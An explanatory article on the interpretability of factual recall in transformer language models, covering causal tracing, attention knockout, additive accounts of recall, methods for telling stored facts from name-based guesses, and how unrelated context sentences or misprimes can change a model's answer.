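# When contextual cues override what a language model stores about a specific entity

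## How a transformer recalls a fact about a named entity

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. From training on a very large body of text, it learns facts about particular people, places and works, and it can recall many of them without looking anything up. For several years researchers have studied the internals of these models to find out where they store facts and how the right one reaches the output. This work is also relevant to a common mistake, in which a model has stored the right fact but gives a different answer because something else in the prompt (the text it receives) suggests one.

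Suppose a user asks a model where a certain journalist was born, and the model correctly answers Glasgow. When the user asks again but first mentions that the journalist works for the BBC, the model answers London. The employer is weak evidence about a birthplace, and the model had already answered correctly without it. This example is invented, but *Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports real cases like it. In one, a model correctly answered French when asked for the original language of the film *A Secret*, but answered Japanese when a sentence about the Honda Civic preceded the question.

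### Stored facts, cues and overrides

A fact has three parts. The entity is the named thing (the Colosseum), the relation is what someone asks about it (its country), and the attribute is the answer (Italy). A stored fact is an attribute of a particular entity that the model can produce from its weights, the numbers set during training, when asked plainly and without help from the prompt. A contextual cue is anything in the prompt, other than the entity's name and the question, that makes some answers more likely. An override occurs when the model gives the stored fact in reply to the plain question but a different answer once a cue is present. An educated guess is an answer that the model, lacking a stored fact, infers from a group the entity seems to belong to. For example, the model might place an unfamiliar person with an Italian name in Italy.

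Establishing that a cue overrode a stored fact requires comparing the model's answers with and without the cue. In one example, Cheng and colleagues gave a large version of Llama-3, Meta's open model, a sentence about a BBC employee followed by an unfinished sentence about where the writer Rudolf Lothar died. The model continued with "London". Given only the unfinished sentence, it had continued with "New", presumably the start of "New York". Lothar died in Budapest, so the added sentence replaced one wrong answer with another rather than overriding a correct one.

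Such cases are common enough to distort a count of overrides. The smaller Llama-3 answered 47.2% of Cheng and colleagues' plain questions correctly. Adding an unrelated sentence changed its answer in 38.3% of cases, but only 11.5% of all cases went from right to wrong, and 7.4% went from wrong to right. Counting every changed answer as an override would overstate the number more than threefold. Even 11.5% is an upper limit, because a correct plain answer can be a lucky guess.

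### The parts of the machine

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, cuts the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea into four: Piet, ro, Men and nea. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vector passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the largest GPT-2. At each token position every layer computes two things and adds them to the vector it received:

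new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, though a later layer's addition can cancel an earlier one. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

The attention output comes from a set of attention heads that run in parallel. Each head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. It gives each available position a weight, with the weights summing to one, and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. The current position "attends to" another when that position's weight is large. Heads cannot read from later positions, so in "The Colosseum is in the country of", the model processes "Colosseum" without the later words that show the question is about a country. A cue before a name can therefore alter the vector that represents the entity, while a cue after the name can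 affect only positions after the name.

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix of weights, applies a function that lets some signals through and damps others, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Researchers often interpret the layer as a memory in which the first matrix detects patterns, such as a particular name, and the second outputs the information associated with them. Many researchers think MLP layers hold much of a model's factual knowledge.

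After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect the result. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is 2.5 higher is about 12 times as probable. Because the conversion from vector to logits is close to linear, whatever a single head or MLP layer adds to the residual stream at the final position can be treated as an amount added to or subtracted from the logit of each possible answer.

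### From the name to the answer

The standard account of recall comes from two studies of older models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used a form of activation patching to find which internal values a correct answer depends on. In activation patching, a researcher copies an internal value from one run of a model into another and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the value helps to cause the output.

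Their version, causal tracing, takes three runs. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record every internal vector. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for the entity's name, which usually makes the prediction wrong. For the third run, they repeat the corrupted one but restore a single clean vector, at one position and layer, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

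Across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer-15 vector at the last token of the entity's name recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP outputs at that token accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6, but attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recognise the entity and add its properties to the vector at its last token, and that attention later moves this information to the end of the prompt. They then rewrote single facts in those layers with a method called ROME.

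In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how the information travels. They introduced attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen positions and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. A large fall means that the answer depends on that route. Information can still pass between the positions in an earlier layer than the blocked one, so they blocked attention over a window of layers at a time, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, a 28-layer model. For each model, they used about 1,200 questions that it answered correctly.

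In Geva and colleagues' account, recall begins with enrichment, in which early MLP layers add many kinds of attributes to the vector at the entity's last token. They observed this with the logit lens, which converts the vector at an intermediate layer to logits as if the model had stopped there. The logits show which words the vector already makes likely, although the approximation is poor in the earliest layers. For Iron Man, the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 included Marvel, Ultron, Avenger, armor and Stark. They then counted how many of the top 50 tokens for each entity occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off ten early MLP layers in a row cut it by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

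Meanwhile, information about the relation reaches the final position. Blocking attention from that position to the words outside the entity's name reduced the probability of the answer by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect in layers below those where the entity's information arrives. Blocking attention to the name itself in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability by up to 60%.

In the last step, attention heads in the upper layers, working at the final position, extract an attribute from the name's enriched vector. For 68.2% of the questions put to GPT-2, at least one attention layer wrote an update whose top token was the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The heads must select the answer from many candidates, since it ranked about 1,000th on average in the enriched vector before a head brought it to the top. Geva and colleagues also found that some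 heads store pairings of entity and attribute in their own weights, so not all the facts are stored in the MLP layers.

### How the early layers read a name

Enrichment is difficult because the parts of a name also appear in other names. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised mechanism in which an MLP layer, at the token "Jordan", combines the two halves of the name into a single internal signal for Michael Jordan. Whenever that signal is active, its outgoing weights add the associated facts.

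A model cannot combine a first name and surname by simple addition. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why with two basketball players, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. Suppose a model scored "basketball" by adding a number for the first name to a number for the surname. The scores of Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would then add up to the same total as those of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If both real players scored high, at least one of the invented ones would too. To distinguish the real players from the invented ones, a model needs layers that respond to both names together.

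The team isolated five MLP layers in a trained model that recalled which sport an athlete plays. Given a two-token name, the layers picked the right sport out of three with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of names. How they did so remained largely unclear. The team tested several simple explanations, rejected most of them, and wrote that they had "mostly failed" at the ambitious version of their goal.

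### What later work changed

Later work has kept the outline of this account better than its details. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats as canonical the view that entity information gathers at the last token of the name and attention carries relation information to later positions. Where the facts are located depends on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the importance of early MLP layers in GPT-style models but found recall more concentrated in attention in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) traced enrichment more closely and found that a given fact has no single circuit and that several routes can each do the same job. A researcher who blocks one route and sees no change therefore cannot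 conclude that the route was unused.

Recall can fail during either enrichment or extraction. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, sorted the wrong answers of three models by whether the right answer had appeared during enrichment. They counted it as present if it ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in the output of at least one MLP layer at the entity's last token. In 77.9% of Llama-2's errors, the right answer was present but the upper layers failed to extract it. The figure was 69.8% for Pythia, a family of open research models, and 32.7% for GPT-J. In many of these cases, the entity was more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one.

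The 1% threshold is generous, since it admits any of 320 tokens in Llama-2. Yu and colleagues asked only plain questions, so the errors are not cases of context overriding a stored fact. But they show that an attribute can be present inside the model and be replaced by another before the output, which raises the question of what happens during extraction.

### Recall as a sum

Geva and colleagues describe a head at the end of the prompt that uses the relation to select the one attribute that fits. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined what individual heads write and found the process less selective. Several components each raise the scores of a range of answers, many of them wrong, and the right answer scores highest because it is the one they have in common.

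They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, which has 2.8 billion weights, and with 106 hand-written prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They kept only prompts for which the right answer had one of the model's ten highest logits, usually the highest. For each prompt they also listed other attributes of the entity (Rome, ancient, ruins) and other possible answers to the question (Albania, Egypt, Greece). These lists let them see what else each component raised, whereas earlier studies had mostly looked at what raised the right answer.

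Their main tool, direct logit attribution, converts what each head or MLP layer adds to the residual stream into logits separately. They extended it by splitting each head's contribution according to the tokens it came from, which is possible because a head's output is a weighted sum over positions. This shows how much of a head's contribution to the "Italy" logit came from "The Colosseum" and how much came from "is in the country of".

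Chughtai and colleagues use this split to define the types of head, and they call the entity the "subject". For a given relation, a head is a subject head if its contribution to the right answer from the entity's tokens is, on average, more than ten times its contribution from the relation's tokens. It is a relation head if the ratio exceeds ten in the other direction, and a mixed head if it falls between these limits. They acknowledge that the limits are somewhat arbitrary and that there is no sharp boundary between mixed heads and the other types.

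Subject heads read the enriched name and write out attributes of the entity, even when the question is about something else. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still adds significantly to the score for "basketball". One head in layer 22 specialises in basketball and attended to Jordan's name fairly steadily whether the prompt was about sport, country or language. Only a handful of heads were found to attend more to the name when the question matched their attribute, and all of them dealt with countries.

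A subject head can extract odd information. When Chughtai and colleagues applied two heads that normally produce countries to the enriched vector for Michael Jordan, one produced "USA", "America" and "Chicago", while the other produced "Jordan" and "Nile", apparently treating the surname as a country.

Relation heads respond to a phrase such as "is in the country of" by raising the scores of many countries at once, largely regardless of the entity. When the outputs of the five strongest relation heads were patched from a prompt about one entity into a prompt about another, performance on sports questions did not fall on average, and one of two measures fell slightly on country questions. MLP layers at the final position behave in much the same way. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, the tokens they raised most were Niger, the start of "Burkina Faso", and Georgia, and France did not stand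 out.

Mixed heads add contributions from the entity's tokens and the relation's tokens. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, one such head in layer 23 gave "French" 1.229 points and "France" 1.176 from the entity's tokens. From the relation's tokens, it gave "French" 0.305 and "France" 0.416. The entity's name alone would have led this head to favor the wrong word, but the word "country" put "France" ahead in total, 1.589 to 1.531.

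Chughtai and colleagues found that no single mechanism dominated factual recall. They attributed 18% of the correct answer's logit to subject heads, 24% to relation heads, 27% to mixed heads and 30% to MLP layers, excluding some components that lowered that logit. Removing the direct contribution of any one of the four raised the model's prediction error for every relation they tested, but by widely varying amounts. On country questions, the error rose by about 710% without relation heads and by about 250% without subject heads. On sports questions, removing subject heads raised it by only 17%.

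They illustrate the principle with arithmetic. To tell whether a number is divisible by 6, a program could memorise every multiple of 6. It could also add one point if the number is divisible by 2 and one point if it is divisible by 3, subtract 1.5, and answer yes if the result is positive, which happens only when both tests pass. Recall resembles the second method, except that its tests are noisy, so wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. On the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" ranked first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third.

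The evidence is limited to a few prompts about categories with common answers, such as sports and countries, and most of the analysis concerns one model. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, some relation heads did favour the right answer while reading only the relation's tokens. One raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. Information about the entity had already moved to the relation's tokens, and blocking that movement removed the preference. The researchers expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits.

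Later work has nonetheless kept the central idea. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* refines the canonical picture by describing several additive mechanisms. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a one-layer model without MLP layers that recalls facts using one relation head and one subject head. The construction proves that splitting the work between two such heads can be enough for simple recall, but not that trained models learn to do this.

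### How a cue could win

If an answer results from a sum, a cue can change the answer without changing the stored fact. The journalist from Glasgow is an example. The logits below are invented, and for simplicity only two answers compete.

| Source of the points (invented) | Glasgow | London |
|---|---:|---:|
| The journalist's name | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| The question about a birthplace | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| **Total for the plain question** | **6.0** | **3.5** |
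| Weak cue added | +0.3 | +2.0 |
| **Total with the weak cue** | **6.3** | **5.5** |
| Strong cue added instead | +0.3 | +3.5 |
| **Total with the strong cue** | **6.3** | **7.0** |

The question slightly favours London because it is the larger city, but the name favours Glasgow more strongly. Without a cue, Glasgow leads by 2.5 points and has a probability of about 92%. The weak cue shifts the scores 1.7 points towards London, which lowers Glasgow's probability to about 69% but doesn't change the answer. The strong cue shifts them 3.2 points, more than Glasgow's original lead, so the answer changes to London and Glasgow's probability falls to about 33%.

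The rule is that the cue wins once its net push towards the wrong answer exceeds the margin by which the right answer led:

cue's points for London − cue's points for Glasgow > plain total for Glasgow − plain total for London

Two models can therefore give the same correct answer to a plain question but differ widely in how easily a cue changes it. The weak cue would have changed the answer of a model with a lead of 0.5. The sum also distinguishes a fact the model has lost from one that a cue outweighs. In the last row, the name still contributes 4.0 points to Glasgow, and Glasgow returns as the answer if the user removes the cue. A cue can also shift the probabilities considerably without changing any answers, and a test that records only the top answer will miss that shift.

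Chughtai and colleagues did not test whether the additive account extends from short prompts to prompts with added context, so applying it there is an inference. They leave some relevant experiments for future work, including a prompt that first forbids the word "Paris" and then asks for the city of the Eiffel Tower. They also warn that splitting a head's contribution by source token may mislead in longer contexts, because models move information between tokens and may store it on intermediate ones. A contribution that seems to come from the question could therefore have originated in the cue.

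The table also assumes that the cue doesn't change the other rows, but a real cue may. An attention head's weights sum to one, so a head that attends to the BBC has less weight left for the journalist's name, and the 4.0 may shrink. If the cue comes before the name, it can also change the enrichment. Either effect would let a cue override the stored fact with a smaller direct contribution than the table indicates.

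Some direct evidence supports the inference. Cheng and colleagues applied patching and knockout to versions of Llama-3, Mistral and Pythia, using prompts that began with an unrelated sentence. They found one route that carried information from the question's entity and another that carried it from the added sentence. Both routes were active regardless of which answer the model gave, and that answer matched the stronger route.

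## Telling a stored fact from an educated guess

A cue can override a fact only if the model has stored it, and a correct answer without the cue does not prove that it has. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that continues "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have learned where Lindgren was born, or only that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. If a cue then changes the answer to "Norway", it has overridden a stored fact only in the first case. In the second, it has replaced one association with another.

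How much a right answer proves depends on how well the model would do by guessing:

odds of a stored fact after a right answer = odds before × (chance of a right answer if stored ÷ chance of a right answer if guessing)

Suppose a model has stored half of the facts in a test and correctly answers 95% of the questions about those facts (these numbers are invented). If guessing from the name succeeds 80% of the time, a correct answer raises the probability that the model has stored the fact only from 50% to 54%. If guessing succeeds 5% of the time, a correct answer raises that probability to 95%.

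### Early evidence from names and word counts

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) illustrates the problem with a quiz contestant who correctly says that the actor Jean Marais's native language was French, then says that Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, spoke Italian. The second answer raises doubt about whether the contestant knew the first or guessed it from Jean, a typical French name. BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, gave the same two answers. For three other French-speaking actors, it answered Albanian, Spanish and English.

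Researchers measured how much BERT relies on helpful names by removing questions that contain them from LAMA, a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank facts. One filter deleted questions whose answer appears inside the entity's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. Another used BERT to predict the language, city or country in which each part of a person's name is common, and deleted the question if the right answer was among the top three predictions. The smaller BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. The remaining questions were probably not much harder in themselves, because a version of BERT that received a vector for the entity instead of its name fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%.

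Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, looked for shortcuts in the training data of 32 BERT-type models. For each entity, they found the possible answer that most often appeared in the same sentence, then estimated how much this co-occurrence raised the model's tendency to predict that answer, including in sentences where it would be wrong, such as "Paris is not the capital of". They estimated that 18.5% of the smaller BERT's predictions depended on which answer appeared most often with the entity, another 12.4% on which answer appeared most often with the question's wording, and only about 3% on the model having seen the exact statement in training. In a version of RoBERTa, a related model, that they trained themselves, co-occurrence with the wording mattered more than co-occurrence with the entity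 (16.6% against 5.8%).

These estimates assume that the researchers accounted for everything that affects both the word counts and the predictions, which nobody can check from the training data alone. Elazar and colleagues also point out that guessing can be reasonable. If a model's training data didn't include Enrico Fermi's birthplace, inferring Rome from his Italian name is better than choosing a city at random.

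Newer models can infer a great deal from a name. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, Inoshita (2026) found that large language models predict nationality better than six classifiers trained for the task, and that their wrong answers tend to fall in the right region. In a follow-up, *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026), Inoshita had a model list famous people with the same or a similar name and took a vote among their nationalities. This gave the correct nationality, out of 99, 81.7% of the time. Because the list could include people with exactly the same name, some of the correct answers may come from memory of the person in question. Even so, if a model can so often get a person's nationality from the name alone, a correct answer is weak evidence that it has stored the fact.

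### Sorting answers with PRISM

Removing helpful names makes a benchmark fairer but doesn't show what happens inside a model when it guesses. To compare guessing with recall, Saynova and colleagues built PRISM (Precise Identification of Scenarios for Model behavior), a procedure that collects prompts that a particular model probably answers in a known way. They applied it to GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2.

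PRISM uses three criteria to classify a model's predictions. A prediction counts as fact completion if the prompt gives an entity and a relation and the model responds with the right type of answer, such as a place when the relation is birthplace. It counts as confident if it appears among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases, such as "was born in" and "is originally from". The last criterion is whether the prediction could come from a heuristic, a shortcut that uses only part of the information in the prompt.

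PRISM uses three filters to detect heuristics. The first checks whether the answer overlaps with the entity's name. The second prompts the model for the country or city where the name is common, and flags the answer if it is among the top ten predictions. The third replaces the name with a pronoun or a general noun. If the model still ranks "London" in its top ten after "She was born in", the wording alone may explain why it answered "London" about a particular woman. Because these filters can miss heuristics, PRISM also estimates whether the model could have memorised the fact, using a threshold of 1,000 views of the entity's Wikipedia page in 2019.

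The criteria define four scenarios. "Heuristics recall" is the educated guess, while "guesswork" means an answer that the model doesn't give consistently.

| Scenario | How Saynova and colleagues collected it | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Wikipedia sentences cut off before an ordinary word | "Nara also enjoyed success in": the |
| Guesswork | Little-known entities, with an answer that appears for only one paraphrase | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": Russia (correct: Berlin) |
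| Heuristics recall | Invented entities, with a confident answer that one filter can explain | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of": Ukraine |
| Exact fact recall | Well-known entities, with a confident, correct answer that no filter flags | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": Singapore |

The invented entities isolate the heuristics, because a model cannot have stored facts about them. GPT-2 XL answered "Ukraine" to six paraphrases of a question about the citizenship of Serok Nuvrome, who does not exist. That answer must come from the form of the name or the wording of the question. Saynova and colleagues generated 1,000 fantasy names and 200 names each for German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese, as well as names for towns, bands, companies and other things. They removed any that matched a real entity in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

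A common test of whether a model knows a fact is to ask the same question in several ways. Consistent answers make a random guess unlikely, but the model could still be inferring the answer from the person's name each time.

The filters also miss some guesses. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident answers about invented entities that no filter could account for. It placed "Nina Schopenhauer" in philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" in anthropology, possibly confusing them with the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. Saynova and colleagues left these cases out of the heuristics set. But only the popularity threshold keeps similar guesses about real people out of the exact-recall set, and it measures how well known the entity is, not whether the model learned the particular fact. One of their examples of exact recall is that Shibuya-kei, a music genre, originated in Japan.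 The model could have guessed this from the name, since Shibuya is a district of Tokyo, and the name filter would not catch such a guess because it covers only people.

### The statements behind the standard account

The usual account of recall relies heavily on Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset. Saynova and colleagues examined the 1,209 statements in it that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They flagged 510 where the model's answer likely rests on a heuristic: 335 because of the wording, 155 because of a person's name and 20 because of both. They judged that the model had probably not memorised 365 statements, because the entities were too obscure. About 172 statements fall in both groups. About 478 (40%) passed both checks, so the model's answers to those may be exact recall.

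Some prompts made the answer easy to guess from their wording. Completing "professionally plays the sport of ice" with "hockey" takes little information about the athlete. In 22 cases, adding noise to the entity's name made the recorded answer more probable, though it should have made it less probable if the model had retrieved a fact about that entity. Eight statements contained the word "not", so the completion counted as correct made them false.

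The audit shows that selecting statements by correctness alone can leave researchers with an unknown mixture of recall and guessing. The 510 flagged answers were not necessarily all guesses, because a filter flags any answer that GPT-2 XL could have reached by a shortcut, even if it had also stored the fact. CounterFact has only one prompt per fact, so Saynova and colleagues could not test confidence, and some of the 478 unflagged answers may be lucky guesses.

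Researchers have continued to select facts by whether the model completes them correctly, even though a correct completion can be a guess. For each of its 17 models, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* used 100 CounterFact statements that the model completed correctly. Its finding that Qwen-based models rely on early attention layers could therefore partly describe how those models guess.

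### How recall and guessing differ inside a model

Saynova and colleagues repeated causal tracing and attention knockout on each scenario separately. They also changed how causal tracing averages its results. Instead of counting the percentage points of probability that a restored value brings back, they counted its share of what the noise had removed:

normalised effect = (probability after restoring − probability with noise) ÷ |probability without noise − probability with noise|

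Suppose noise lowers one answer's probability from 70% to 10% and another's from 3% to 1%, and restoring some internal value recovers half of each loss. The raw effects are 30 percentage points and 1 percentage point, so the more probable answer dominates the average. The normalised effect, which divides the recovered probability by the loss, is 0.5 for both.

Only exact fact recall showed a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the entity's last token, which Meng and colleagues had interpreted as where the model recalls stored facts. For guesswork and generic text, the values that mattered most were in late layers at the end of the prompt. No position stood out for heuristics recall, although the entity's last token mattered more than in generic text. Results from the two Llama 2 models supported the same conclusions.

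The researchers then mixed 330 prompts from exact recall, 340 from heuristics recall and 330 from guesswork. The mixture showed the recall peak, even though two-thirds of its prompts came from scenarios that do not show it on their own. The peak was stronger without normalisation, probably because the model is more confident when it recalls a fact. Saynova and colleagues do not treat this as proof that the earlier results came from a mixture. But a recall peak in averaged results is not enough to infer that the model recalled most of the answers.

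Attention knockout also separated the scenarios. In GPT-2 XL, blocking attention from the final position to the entity's name lowered the answer's probability by about 80% for exact recall, compared with the 60% that Geva and colleagues measured on CounterFact. The drop was about 40% for guesswork, 7% for generic text and almost nothing for heuristics recall. Blocking attention to the other words in early layers lowered the probability by about 50% for guesswork and 15 to 45% for exact recall, so the wording of the question matters less when the model has a fact to retrieve.

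The near-zero figure for heuristics recall combines two small effects in opposite directions. Blocking attention to the name raised the probability of answers that came from the wording of the question, which makes sense if the name had been favoring other answers. It only slightly lowered the probability of answers that came from the name, which is puzzling because those answers should depend on it. Information about the name might still reach the final position through the words that follow the name, but Saynova and colleagues did not test this and call for deeper analysis.

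The end of the prompt mattered more for the models' low-probability predictions than for their high-probability ones. Part of the difference between recall and guessing may therefore reflect the model's confidence rather than whether it has stored the fact.

These results are all averages over many prompts. To judge single answers, Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network, with one layer of 50 neurons, to identify a prompt's scenario from its causal-tracing results. It was right 72% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 78% for the smaller Llama 2 and 74% for the larger one, where chance would give 25%. Of the 225 GPT-2 XL test prompts it labelled as exact recall, meaning that the model used a stored fact, 45 belonged to other scenarios.

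The test also leaves out the hardest case, a famous person whose name suggests the right answer, as Astrid Lindgren's may. PRISM's recall set excludes any answer that the filters can trace to the name, and its heuristics set contains only invented entities. The classifier may have learned partly to tell well-known names from invented ones, so its accuracy doesn't show how well it would do on Lindgren.

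### Neurons that respond to one entity

Another approach is to look for a part of the model that is specific to the entity, since a guess based on the entity's group doesn't require one. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven models for single MLP neurons tied to one entity. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to a person's grandmother. A neuron here is one detector in an MLP layer's first matrix, together with the output it triggers in the second.

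They chose 200 popular entities, mostly places, well-known people, and films and series, and put each name into phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For every neuron, they recorded the activation at the last token of the name. They converted it to a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations it lies from the neuron's average on 399 general prompts. Each neuron then received a score:

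stability = (mean z-score)² ÷ (standard deviation of the z-scores + a tiny constant)

A neuron scores highly if it responds to the name strongly and about equally in every phrase. With a mean response of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, its score is 100. If the standard deviation is 5, the score drops to 20. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model became the candidate cell for that entity.

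In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of the candidates were in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions belonged to "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also ordinary words. The search did not favour early layers, so the result fits the idea that a model's early layers identify which entity a name refers to.

Yona and colleagues tested whether the cells affect the model's answers, because a stable response shows only a correlation. They multiplied a cell's activation by a negative number. At −3, a measure of how well the model recalled facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the same measure for Donald Trump fell only to 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 produced a similarly selective loss without making the model malfunction.

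This intervention does more than remove the neuron, which a multiplier of 0 would do. A multiplier of −3 makes the neuron subtract three times what it normally adds. The loss shows that the neuron can disrupt recall about one entity, but it is weaker evidence that recall normally depends on the neuron.

Yona and colleagues also ran the reverse test, activating a cell when the name was missing. They replaced the name with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the vector at X to an average over entities, and then switched on a single cell. They report results for 109 questions about entities with working cells, all of which the model could answer when given the name. An answer counted as right if its first token was among the model's top five predictions. The model got 63.3% of the questions right with the matching cell switched on, compared with 1.8% (two questions) with only the average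 vector or with another entity's cell.

Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same cell. "FBI" and its full form also shared a cell, as did "Paris" in several scripts. Yona and colleagues conclude that the cells represent the entity's identity, not a particular string of letters. But Madrid shares a cell with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Japan with the Empire of Japan, and Troy with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end with the same word, and the method reads activations at the last token, so some cells may respond partly to that word.

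The choice of entities limits the claim most. Paris and Obama appear very often in training data, so a model may have neurons for them but not for a minor novelist. Yet models are most likely to guess about obscure people. The injection result also depends on tuning. Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths, from 1 to 200, and kept the best one for each entity, which they acknowledge may be optimistic compared with a fixed strength. A stricter control would be to inject the cell of a similar entity, such as another American president, which would help show whether a cell supplies facts about the individual or the group.

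The evidence is also much weaker outside the Qwen family. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, but models from other developers had fewer cells that passed the suppression test. In three of those four models, most of the cells that passed then failed the injection test.

| Model | Cells that passed suppression | Of these, passed injection |
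|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

These models may represent an entity across many neurons, which a search for single neurons would miss. A failed search is therefore not evidence that the model lacks facts about the entity.

### Establishing that there was a fact to override

A model can also have a working entity cell for a writer without having stored a particular fact, such as the writer's birthplace. Yona and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on 262 questions about entities with working cells, and the right answer was among its top five predictions for only 109. PRISM's internal patterns are closer to the fact itself, but they are clearest as averages, and the classifier that judges single answers makes too many mistakes to be relied on for any one answer. The most useful evidence for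 a single fact is still the model's answer, provided that the researcher chooses questions for which guessing would fail.

One option is to ask about the same fact using another name for the entity. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) did this with 13 models in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test of that model, 23.7% of such question pairs produced one right and one wrong answer. Aliases and abbreviations caused more changes than differences in spelling.

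If a model answers correctly when the name offers no hint, that is good evidence that it has stored the fact. A wrong answer is only weak evidence that the fact is missing, because the model may have stored it but failed to connect it with that name. An alias can also make guessing easier. "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" is a better clue to a Portuguese-speaking country than "Pelé", so a model that places the footballer in Brazil when given his full name may be guessing from the name.

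A wrong answer to the plain question does not prove that the weights lack the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models passages from Wikipedia that stopped just before a fact was complete. They counted the fact as encoded if a model usually completed it or usually answered a question placed after the same passage. They selected facts that a reader could not guess from the passage, and switched off step-by-step reasoning so that the model could not reason its way to a guess.

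Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95 to 98% of the 2,150 facts. Without reasoning, however, these models could not recall 25 to 33% of the facts when asked about them in four ways, two of which reversed the question. If a model can produce a fact only after reading the surrounding passage, the fact is in its weights but is not a stored fact as defined earlier. A misleading cue cannot override such a fact, because the model would have failed the plain question anyway.

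The greater danger in counting overrides is that the model guessed the right answer instead of recalling it, so Cheng and colleagues' 11.5% is only an upper limit. A researcher could tighten this limit by checking, before adding any cue, that the model gives the right answer to several paraphrases of the question. The researcher could then ask the question about invented people with similar names to estimate how often guessing produces that answer. If it rarely does, the model has probably stored the fact. Daniel Ceccaldi is a better test case than Jean Marais because his name hints at a language other than French, so a model that says he spoke French is less likely to have guessed from his name.

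## An unrelated sentence that changes the answer

Cheng and colleagues placed true but unrelated sentences before questions. The Honda sentence that changed an answer from French to Japanese and the BBC sentence that led to London as a place of death both come from this experiment. In another case, a model without an added sentence gave English as the original language of the film *A Hunting Accident*. It answered Italian after a sentence about the opera composer Amilcare Ponchielli and Japanese after one about the Toyota Alphard. The film is Soviet and its language is Russian, so all three answers are wrong, and the added sentences did not override a correct answer.

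Another example looks more like an override. Pythia-12B correctly named "Wyoming" as a neighbour of Montana, but answered "Germany" after a sentence about Cologne Cathedral.

### Mispriming

Kassner and Schütze (2019) had already found a similar effect in BERT. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, they borrowed the idea of priming from psychology, where one stimulus influences a person's response to the next. They put a misleading word and a question mark before a fill-in-the-blank sentence and called this mispriming. BERT normally named Toyota as the owner of Lexus, but it named Microsoft when the sentence began with "Microsoft?".

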